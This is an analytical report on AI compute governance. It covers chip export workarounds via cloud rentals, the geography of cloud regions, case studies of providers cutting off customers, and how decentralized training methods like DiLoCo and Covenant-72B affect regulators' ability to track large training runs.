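The United States put iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, on its trade blacklist in 2019. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported, based on accounts from unnamed employees, that iFlytek was renting Nvidia A100 chips, which US rules had barred exporters from selling to China since the previous autumn. Renting the chips did not in itself breach the export rules as the Commerce Department then interpreted them.

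**Chinese universities and institutes.** Reuters found stronger evidence in public tender documents in August 2024. At least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services. Shenzhen University, for example, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s. Amazon said it complied with American law. Even at $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys only about 2 × 10^22 operations on H100s, one five-hundredth of the EU's threshold.

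In this case, the university used Amazon's chips through a much smaller reseller, even though Amazon is one of the large companies that Egan and Heim expected to have the staff and money for customer checks. If Amazon checks only the reseller, its own procedures, however careful, don't apply to the reseller's customers.

The Wall Street Journal reported a much larger deal in November 2025, in which the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for roughly $100 million and its customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. A cluster of that size could pass the EU's threshold in about 50 days. The deal appears to have been legal at the time, as long as the work was not for the Chinese military or weapons programmes, and INF Tech said it did no military research. The cluster would be several times over the new rule's limit for customers headquartered in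 China.

The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. Non-Chinese companies owned and ran the data centres, and the newspaper's sources said the leases complied with American rules. The report relied on people with knowledge of the arrangements, so the location of any particular training run remains unconfirmed.

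The allegations about Megaspeed concern chips that may have physically reached China. If that happened without a licence, it was illegal regardless of the rules on renting.

Switching costs probably did little to deter these customers. They wanted chips they couldn't buy at home, and many providers were eager for new business.

### Where the rentable chips are

An authority can most easily enforce its rules on data centres in its own country. To find out which countries have this advantage, researchers led by Vili Lehdonvirta at the University of Oxford listed the "cloud regions" of six large providers in October 2023: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area. Customers must choose a region when renting chips, so the researchers could see on the providers' websites which chips each region offered.

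In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins report 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these regions, 101 offered at least one of the Nvidia chips they looked for.

| Location | Regions with Nvidia AI chips | With A100s (2020) | With H100s (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| China | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| European Union | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Rest of the world | 41 | 13 | 0 |

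Only the United States and the Netherlands had regions with H100s, then the best chip for training. The US government could therefore have supervised almost all the H100s that these six companies rented out. Most countries had no region, and according to the paper, poorer countries in this position have little chance of influencing AI through compute.

The census counts cloud regions but not the chips in them, so a region with 20,000 H100s looks the same as one with 20. Providers keep the number of chips in each region secret. The census also leaves out Google's own chips, private clusters and all the smaller clouds.

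In October 2023 the census found only V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, in Indonesia and Malaysia. Two years later Indosat had its GB200s in Indonesia. A repeat of the census would have missed them because Indosat was not one of the six providers it covered, and an authority that followed only the largest clouds would have missed them too.

A register of data centres would fill some of these gaps. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention that Norway now requires data centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. This kind of requirement applies to small clouds as well as to Amazon.

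### How much one careless provider matters

The answer depends on how large the careless provider is relative to the training runs the authority wants to know about. The table assumes the chips run for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, and compares them with the world's tracked AI compute at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Size of training run | H100s needed | Share of the world's AI compute |
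|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (EU threshold) | 3,200 | 0.016% |
| 10^26 operations (California's threshold) | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| 10^27 operations | 320,000 | 1.6% |

Even excellent identity checks at the hyperscalers give little protection at the EU's threshold. If providers with 99% of the world's compute checked every customer perfectly, the other 1% would still be 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 60 training runs at the threshold at once. The authority would need nearly every medium-sized provider, including those in other countries, to check its customers carefully.

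A run of 10^27 operations needs slightly more compute than SpaceXAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre. Very few smaller clouds could have that much to spare, and those that did would be well known to Nvidia, their lenders and the local power company. For runs of this size, an authority could ignore all but perhaps a dozen companies.

California's threshold of 10^26 operations lies between the two. If 200 smaller clouds shared 20% of the world's compute equally, each would have about 20,000 H100-equivalents, too few to reach that threshold in 90 days. In reality, a few have far more and most have far less. The authority would have to watch the larger ones, but a careless provider with 500 chips would hardly matter, because it would need almost 16 years to reach the threshold.

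A careless provider could matter even if it owns few chips. It might resell capacity from a larger cloud, as the intermediary did for Shenzhen University, so a rule should extend to whoever finally uses the chips. Or a developer might combine chips from several providers, each too small to attract attention. How well that works depends on how well a model can be trained across machines that are far apart.

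## What happened when cloud providers cut off customers

A provider that catches a customer breaking the rules can close its account. This threat works only if closure hurts and the customer can't quickly carry on elsewhere. In the three best-documented cases, one customer, which other providers refused to serve, was offline for five weeks, another was offline for about a week, and the third had moved much of its data before the cut-off. There seems to be no public case of a cloud provider cutting off a large AI developer for breaking a rule, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of customer.

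### Parler and Amazon

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Amazon suspended Parler's account after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which users had planned and supported on the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Parler back online after getting boot from Amazon over riot* (2021) reports that Amazon had repeatedly warned Parler about violent posts, but Amazon gave only about a day's notice of the suspension.

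Parler's chief executive, John Matze, expected the site to be down for up to a week. He said the company had prepared by avoiding Amazon's proprietary services. In fact the site was gone from 10 January to 15 February, The New York Times (2021) reported, which is 36 days. In late January it was still a static page with a "technical difficulties" notice and a few messages, according to Snopes' *Is Parler Being Supported by a Russian Company?*

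If Matze was right about the software, Parler's main obstacle was finding companies willing to do business with it. Matze said its email and text-message suppliers had dropped it too. Money was probably not the problem, since Parler's main funder was the wealthy Republican donor Rebekah Mercer, according to Data Center Dynamics. Parler sued Amazon but didn't get its service back. It finally found SkySilk, a small Los Angeles cloud provider whose chief executive said the company "advocates the right to private judgment" (Turton, 2021, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*). When the site returned, users' older posts were missing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021).

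### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara after the European Union sanctioned the refiner on 18 July 2025. Employees lost access to Outlook email and Teams messaging.

Reports differ on how long the outage lasted. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* cites Reuters' sources, who dated the cut-off to a Tuesday, apparently 22 July. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates it to a Monday, apparently 28 July. Microsoft restored the services on Wednesday 30 July, according to ThePrint, so the outage lasted eight days or two. Eight is more likely, because the Delhi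 High Court had already issued a notice on Nayara's lawsuit by the end of 28 July.

Nayara got new email accounts from Rediff, an Indian company, but they couldn't restore old messages stored with Microsoft. Nayara recovered fully only because Microsoft reversed its decision just before the court hearing. Nayara had accused Microsoft of acting on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. A cloud provider that disconnected an AI developer based on its own reading of the law could face a similar lawsuit.

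### Unit 8200 and Microsoft

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The Guardian's report had given the unit seven weeks' warning.

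By then the unit had probably moved much of the data. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have taken the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article (excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) puts the total Israeli military data on Microsoft's Dutch servers at 11,500 terabytes. At the speed and price assumed earlier for training data, moving all of it would take about 11 days and cost $575,000.

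The Israeli military was already using Amazon's facial recognition service in early 2024, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, which cites the Guardian.

Israeli officials said they had backed up the data and that the cut-off did not damage operations, though they would probably not have disclosed any damage. The backup seems to have been incomplete. According to court filings from an American prosecution, described in The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, Israeli authorities have been unable since September 2025 to open the original recordings of a suspect's calls. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had already given the FBI copies of six of the recordings.

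The case also shows how much a provider can learn without reading a customer's files. Microsoft examined its own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, and found evidence that the unit had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. But Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources knew things Microsoft could not find out under its privacy commitments. Usage records may similarly be more useful for checking a tip about an AI developer than for discovering the problem. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that Microsoft completed its inquiry in June 2026 and said it would tighten human-rights controls on its work with national security agencies.

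### AI developers in 2026

The closest case to an AI developer losing its compute is Poolside, a start-up that trains models for writing software. In October 2025 CoreWeave (2025) announced that it would supply Poolside with more than 40,000 Nvidia chips. CoreWeave was also supposed to fill Horizon, a huge data centre that Poolside was planning in Texas. Poolside couldn't get the first cluster running by CoreWeave's deadline and the two companies ended their contract, according to the Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through*. A $2 billion funding round also collapsed, and Poolside held talks with Google and other clouds about reviving the project. Poolside lost planned chips over a missed deadline, so the case is limited evidence about what would happen if a provider disconnected a developer for breaking a rule. It suggests that a developer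 who loses a large supplier may have trouble raising the money to replace it.

Anthropic has faced two threats to its compute. The first came from the US government in February 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity" with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, his statement would have forced them to choose between the military and one of their largest AI customers.

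Cloud providers didn't have to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) argued that the wider ban went beyond the law, which covers only products and services bound for the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Google and Amazon went on to do more business with Anthropic, whose current minimum commitments to them begin in April and May 2026. Cloud companies will probably read an order to drop a valuable customer as narrowly as they can, so a law that relies on such orders would need to be precise.

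The second threat came from a supplier, SpaceX. When it began renting chips to Anthropic in May, Elon Musk wrote that it "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such clause. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Later that month, Musk promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the chips back if compute became very scarce (The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*).

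The companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts it at about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once SpaceX delivers everything. SpaceX would lose that income if it removed Anthropic and couldn't find another tenant. It already makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk may have the contractual power to end the deal, but the income gives him a very strong reason not to do so over safety concerns.

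Smaller developers can lose access without breaking any rule. In April 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft and other clouds were diverting Nvidia chips from AI start-ups to their own teams and larger customers. Arcee had the same trouble at Amazon, despite committing to spend $8 million there over three years. It ended up running most of its models on smaller clouds, as Perloff, in *AWS Is Overloaded. These Cloud Startups Are Picking Up the Slack*, reports. (OpenAI's decision to cut off the coding company Cursor, with about ten weeks' notice according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition* (2026), concerned access to models rather than chips.)

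### Why some customers recovered faster

The table also includes a case from *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (Hale, 2026), in which Railway, a company that hosts other developers' applications, said Google had wrongly suspended its account.

| Customer and provider | Date | Reason | Service withdrawn | Recovery | Where the customer went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
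| Parler, Amazon | January 2021 | Violent posts | Web hosting | 36 days; older posts missing | SkySilk |
| Nayara, Microsoft | July 2025 | EU sanctions | Email and messaging | 2 or 8 days | Rediff for new email, then back to Microsoft |
| Unit 8200, Microsoft | September 2025 | Mass surveillance | Some storage and AI services | Much of the data apparently moved beforehand; some recordings still out of reach in October 2026 | Reportedly planned to use Amazon |
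| Poolside, CoreWeave | Late 2025 | Missed deadline | Planned AI chips | Talks with new partners months later | Approached Google and others |
| Railway, Google | Reported June 2026 | Google's mistake, according to Railway | Cloud account | Major outage | No move reported |

All five cases made the news, and only Poolside's involved compute for training large models. The table would leave out customers who moved in an afternoon and small companies that never recovered. The cases can suggest what matters in a cut-off, but averaging their recovery times would be meaningless.

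Warning time made a large difference. Unit 8200 had 50 days to copy data while its account still worked, but Nayara and Railway had no such chance. Dependence on the provider's own software mattered most for Nayara, because a new email service could not replace years of messages in Outlook. Parler claimed to depend little on its provider's software, but it still took the longest to recover because so few companies would serve it.

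An AI developer can protect its work fairly cheaply by copying it to another cloud. In the earlier example, copying a trillion-weight model's saved state cost $800, so daily copies during a 90-day run would cost $72,000. If the provider closed the account without warning, the developer would lose at most a day of training, worth about $1.1 million in a $100 million run. A developer that kept its only copy with the provider and lost it on day 60 would lose $67 million of work.

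Replacing the chips used for AI training is much harder than replacing web hosting. SkySilk could host a social network, but few clouds can spare, at short notice, the thousands of chips that a large training run needs. That shortage makes removal a serious threat to AI developers.

Amazon's reasons for dropping Parler were widely known, but a provider might close an AI developer's account without telling anyone. Another provider could then accept the developer without knowing why it had been cut off. To prevent this, an authority would have to warn the other providers. The developer would need a way to appeal, since a mistaken warning could shut it out of the whole market.

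A long notice period gives a customer time to correct a mistake like the one Railway described, but it also gives a developer time to finish the run or take the model elsewhere. An authority could instead have the provider stop the chips immediately and keep the files safe until a hearing. If the authority was wrong, the developer would have lost some time but not its model. A developer with a copy elsewhere could still restart if it found enough chips.

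### Customers who left and customers who said they would

Cut-offs can also frighten customers who have done nothing wrong, as the theory of overused hubs predicts. Berger warns that security agencies may avoid private providers, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs become common. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, has called for independent data centres.

In Europe, the main fear is that the US government could order an American company to withdraw its services. The best-known incident involved the International Criminal Court. After President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that he had lost his Microsoft email account and switched to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court as a whole. That October, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the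 court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, which a German government-owned company developed.

Other European organisations have made or announced similar changes. The table gives their status on the date shown.

| Organisation | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | Microsoft office software to openDesk | Planned, October 2025 |
| Danish digital ministry | Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, a free alternative | Announced, June 2025 |
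| Airbus | Important business applications to a European cloud | Preparing a tender, December 2025 |
| Austrian armed forces | Microsoft Office to LibreOffice on about 16,000 computers | Completed, September 2025 |
| German state of Schleswig-Holstein | Over 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software | Completed, October 2025 |

Both completed migrations began well before Khan lost his email, so that incident can't have caused them. They also replaced office software, which is very different from moving a training cluster. Airbus's plan is closer to a change of cloud provider, but its head of digital technology told The Register she saw only about an 80% chance of finding a suitable European one.

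Market data up to mid-2025 show no large shift by European customers away from foreign cloud providers. Synergy Research Group estimated that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, then stayed at about that level. Those figures are too early to reflect any effect of the later announcements.

American providers have tried to reassure their European customers. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026. These measures may not satisfy a customer who fears an American order, because an American company still owns each service.

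A shift to European clouds would change which government has the most influence in overseeing AI developers. If a French developer moved from Amazon to a French provider, American officials would lose a source of information, while French and EU officials would find it easier to inspect the data centre. The French developer Mistral announced its own cloud in June 2025, with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. At the speed assumed earlier for a GB200, they could reach the EU's threshold in about a week. But the chips would still come from an American company, so the US government could restrict future deliveries even if it could no longer have the service switched off.

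## What decentralized training experiments have achieved

A developer that loses its cloud provider usually needs another one with thousands of connected chips available. Decentralized training could remove that need by spreading one run over machines in many places that exchange data over the internet. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B in March 2026, used about a twentieth of the compute threshold for the EU's extra duties, and roughly a thousandth of what the largest models of 2025 needed. Decentralized runs could pass the EU threshold within a year or two. They generally need more compute to reach the same quality, but the cost of switching cloud providers does almost nothing to discourage developers from using them.

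### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. After every step, the groups average their proposed changes to the weights so all the copies stay identical. Each group's changes take up about as much space as the model. For a model with 72 billion weights, at four bytes each, that is 288 gigabytes per step. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second can send this in about six seconds, while a connection that uploads 110 megabits per second takes almost six hours.

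Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of the 235,000 updates would take eight days.

Every group also has to wait for the slowest one. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). (This Agora is a training system, unrelated to the AGORA database of AI laws.) Volunteers' machines drop out far more often.

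### Training alone, then combining

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps, and only then do the sites combine their changes:

new shared weights = old shared weights − average of (old shared weights − each site's weights)

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 at two sites. After 100 steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The average drop is 0.08, so both sites continue from 0.92. DiLoCo also applies momentum to the average change, which moves the weight a little further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. The sites communicate once instead of 100 times. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

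Later methods also make each message smaller. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, which divides the changes to the model's weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each change sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each site keeps the changes it didn't send, scales them to 95% of their value, and adds them to the next round's changes.

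The copies of the model drift apart while the sites train separately, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI cites experiments in which using eight sites instead of one had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute to match a run on a single cluster.

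### The main runs

The operation totals in the table are estimates that assume six operations per weight per token, except for the Pluralis-8B total, which its developers measured. The last two columns show how many times larger each run would need to be to reach the European and Californian thresholds.

| Run | Machines | Weights | Tokens | Operations | To reach 10^25 | To reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
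| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 167 times | 1,670 times |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Up to 20 sites at once, each with at least eight B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 times | 208 times |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5B model (April 2026) | Eight groups of Google's own chips | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 times | 3,300 times |
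| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 times | 3,300 times |

The start-up Prime Intellect trained a single model, INTELLECT-1, across sites on different continents. The sites spent about 18% of their time exchanging data, and the resulting model was mediocre. It averaged 57.7% on seven standard tests, compared with 61.3% for Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text.

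Covenant-72B did much better, averaging 69.6% on the same tests (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). K2, a model of similar size trained in one cluster on somewhat more text, averaged 69.3%, and Llama 2 70B averaged 71.3%. The training data differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but decentralization doesn't seem to have reduced quality much. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, so Covenant-72B roughly equalled a model almost three years old.

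Anyone with a server containing eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join the Covenant run without approval. A blockchain network called Bittensor coordinated the participants and rewarded them for useful work. To detect cheating, a validator program tested whether each participant's changes improved the model, and whether they did so more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 in each round.

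Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second, but at that speed a site would need about ten minutes, not 70 seconds, to fetch a 2-gigabyte update from each of 19 other sites. The sites probably had more bandwidth, as one would expect of servers with eight B200s. This was therefore probably a run across many small data-centre installations rather than people's homes.

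The training of Pluralis-8B came closer to using home computers. A consumer graphics card can't hold a large model, so the start-up Pluralis Research divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each machine only one. The machines compressed intermediate results about a hundredfold before passing them to the next stage. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued throughout. The system processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s with the same nominal computing power would have.

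Google's experiments aimed instead to keep a training run going when some of its chips failed. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) divided the model's weights into 24 pieces. At every step, each group of chips sends one piece to a central program, which merges it with the same piece from whichever other groups are ready. Groups that have processed more text count for more in the merge, and if one group fails, the others continue without waiting for it.

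Models of up to 9 billion weights trained across eight groups of chips did as well as ordinarily trained ones. In a simulation of failures among 1.2 million chips, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for the usual method. It could also use two generations of Google's chips together without reducing model quality.

Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States linked at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centres can provide. He estimates that a run across eight data centres needs 0.84 gigabits per second with this method instead of 198.

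### How far behind the frontier

According to a December 2025 review by Epoch AI, the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B's training compute was within the range of those earlier runs, so it did little to close the gap, and no group appears to have published a larger decentralized run since. The largest models are probably trained with even more compute now.

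Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier training had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But the 20-fold figure depends heavily on growth from a tiny base. Between INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, compute grew eightfold in 15 months, or about fivefold a year. That is about the same rate as frontier training, so the gap would not close if both rates held. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they give some reason to doubt that 20-fold growth will continue.

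Legal thresholds are much easier to reach than the frontier because they stay fixed until somebody changes them. If decentralized runs grew 20-fold a year from March 2026, they would reach 10^25 operations around March 2027 and 10^26 by the end of that year; with fivefold growth, they would do so in early 2028 and mid-2029. Covenant-72B already used almost five times the revoked executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, but it was trained on ordinary text, so the order would not have covered it.

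A lack of money probably won't prevent a run from reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the main start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million. That would pay for ten such runs on rented clusters, at the earlier estimate of $14 million each.

Epoch AI looked at two older networks to judge how much further decentralized training runs could grow. Volunteers in the protein-simulation project Folding@home once supplied enough computing power to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy a data centre capable of 3 × 10^27 operations in the same period. Neither network could simply switch to training AI. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train models, and Kryś and colleagues warn against translating Folding@home's raw speed directly into training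 speed. Epoch AI concluded that decentralized developers were unlikely to gather enough compute for a frontier training run this decade.

A developer that can get a centralized cluster usually has little reason to train without one. Prime Intellect, for example, had hoped to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, and it used a centralized setup for its larger INTELLECT-3 run that year.

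Reinforcement learning is an exception, because the machines that write the model's practice answers can work separately and use a slightly outdated copy of it. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. Kryś and colleagues expect this later stage of training to suit scattered machines especially well, but they also cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from.

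### Linked data centres, volunteers and hidden runs

People use "decentralized training" for three activities that pose very different problems for an authority.

**A company linking its own data centres.** OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the main reason is electricity, since five gigawatts is hard to find in one place. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build larger single sites first.

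When one organisation controls every site in a training run, Kryś and colleagues call the training "distributed" rather than "decentralized". The organisation keeps its legal duties, and each site is large enough to see from space. If the organisation rents all the sites from one cloud provider, that provider can add up the chip-hours. The authority only has to write rules that count the whole run, not the work done in each building.

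Groups that train models on volunteers' pooled machines want attention. They publish their code and results, and Pluralis showed its run on a public dashboard. But a cloud provider that rented eight B200s to one of Covenant's participants would have seen only a small customer, whose share of the run's compute was about 0.3% of the EU's threshold. An authority would learn more from the organisers than from the cloud provider.

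A company designed and launched each of these runs. Pluralis operates a gatekeeper program that admits every new machine, and its services monitor the run and save copies of its progress. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through commercial storage from Cloudflare, an American internet company. An authority could serve an order on any of these companies. If nobody controlled a run, it would be less clear who had to report it. But Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training network was fully decentralized yet, although some aimed to be.

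There seems to be no public case of a developer using decentralized training to hide a large model from oversight. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a modelling study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rahman (2026) judged that developers could evade compute thresholds at extra cost, and recommended countermeasures such as whistleblowing and chip tracking.

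### Does it undermine oversight?

Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralized training could let more people obtain powerful models, make a dangerous model harder for authorities to stop, make training harder to detect, and make it easier for developers to split a run among providers to stay below a threshold. Ansari also lists distributed training among the main threats to compute-based governance, and notes that software that identifies training becomes less accurate when a run is spread across providers.

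The concern that decentralized training will spread powerful models is currently weak, because anyone can download open-weight models that are much better than Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues think this concern would matter more if companies stopped releasing such models. Decentralized training would then be one of the few ways for outsiders to get a new large model.

Shutting a model down is harder. Running an open-weight model for many users still takes a lot of specialised chips, which are usually in data centres that an authority can find. But if a peer-to-peer network both trained and ran the model, an authority might have no company it could order to shut the model down and no building to inspect. Some developers of these networks acknowledge that they have not yet solved this problem.

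The usual reply to concerns about detection is that spreading a training run across many sites wastes compute. The wasted operations would still count toward a compute threshold. Epoch AI's figures suggest a sixfold loss for 10,000 sites, so a run of 10^25 operations would produce a model about as good as a centralized run of 1.7 × 10^24. The developer would therefore reach the threshold with a much weaker model than its competitors had. The penalty may be smaller for large models, since Douillard and colleagues found that their method compared better with ordinary training as models grew.

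A decentralized run also needs at least as many chips as a centralized one. At Covenant's settings, 17 sites would have needed about 80 days to process all the text. Reaching 10^25 operations in the same time would take about 2,800 B200s instead of 135, even with no further loss of efficiency. Someone would have to buy those chips, and the sale would appear in the seller's records. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful, and suggest focusing them more on memory and the networking equipment inside servers.

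A training run is also harder to hide when more people know about it. At the same contribution per participant as Covenant, a run 21 times as large would have needed about 1,500 participants, far too many to keep a secret. This argument is weaker for a single developer that owns all the machines, because it might need only a few dozen employees who understood the project, although any of them could report it.

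These replies work best for frontier models. A frontier run needs so many chips that spreading them across many sites would be very expensive and still hard to hide, and the largest companies can also adopt any improvement in decentralized methods. The replies work less well for a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations, which a few thousand chips can reach. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit which models a government can regulate if enforcement depends on training happening in large data centres. A higher threshold would be harder for decentralized runs to reach, but it would also exempt more models.

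Governments may not want to prevent decentralized training altogether. It could let people outside a few large companies build their own models, and let institutions such as hospitals contribute to training without handing over their records. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay far behind the frontier and society has good enough defences against misuse.

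### Lock-in and scattered runs

Switching costs barely constrain a developer that trains this way, because it can add a site with another provider without leaving its current ones. In the Covenant run, participants joined and left while training continued. A new site mainly needed a copy of the model, which is about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Moving that copy would cost about $7 at the 5 cents per gigabyte assumed earlier.

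Low-communication methods also cut the data transfer fees that could once have discouraged splitting a run between clouds. Each Covenant site uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round for roughly 5,500 rounds, which would cost about $550. Sending every change at full size after every step would have cost about $2.4 million per site, compared with about $50,000 to rent eight chips for the same 80 days at $3.30 per chip-hour.

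Long contracts could have slightly more effect, because a developer that trained elsewhere while its contracted chips sat idle would pay for computing twice. But, like Anthropic, it could use those chips for other work, and a new developer may have no such contract.

In the earlier inequality, s is therefore close to zero for this developer, but q, the loss from using worse hardware, might still deter it. If spreading a run over eight sites raised the compute needed by half, a $100 million run would cost $50 million more. No company would pay that to avoid a $4 million reporting burden, but one that expected to lose $200 million if the authority stopped its project might. If Google's results hold for larger models, the extra cost across a few well-connected sites could be far below $50 million. The developer would face this extra cost even if customers could change clouds for free.
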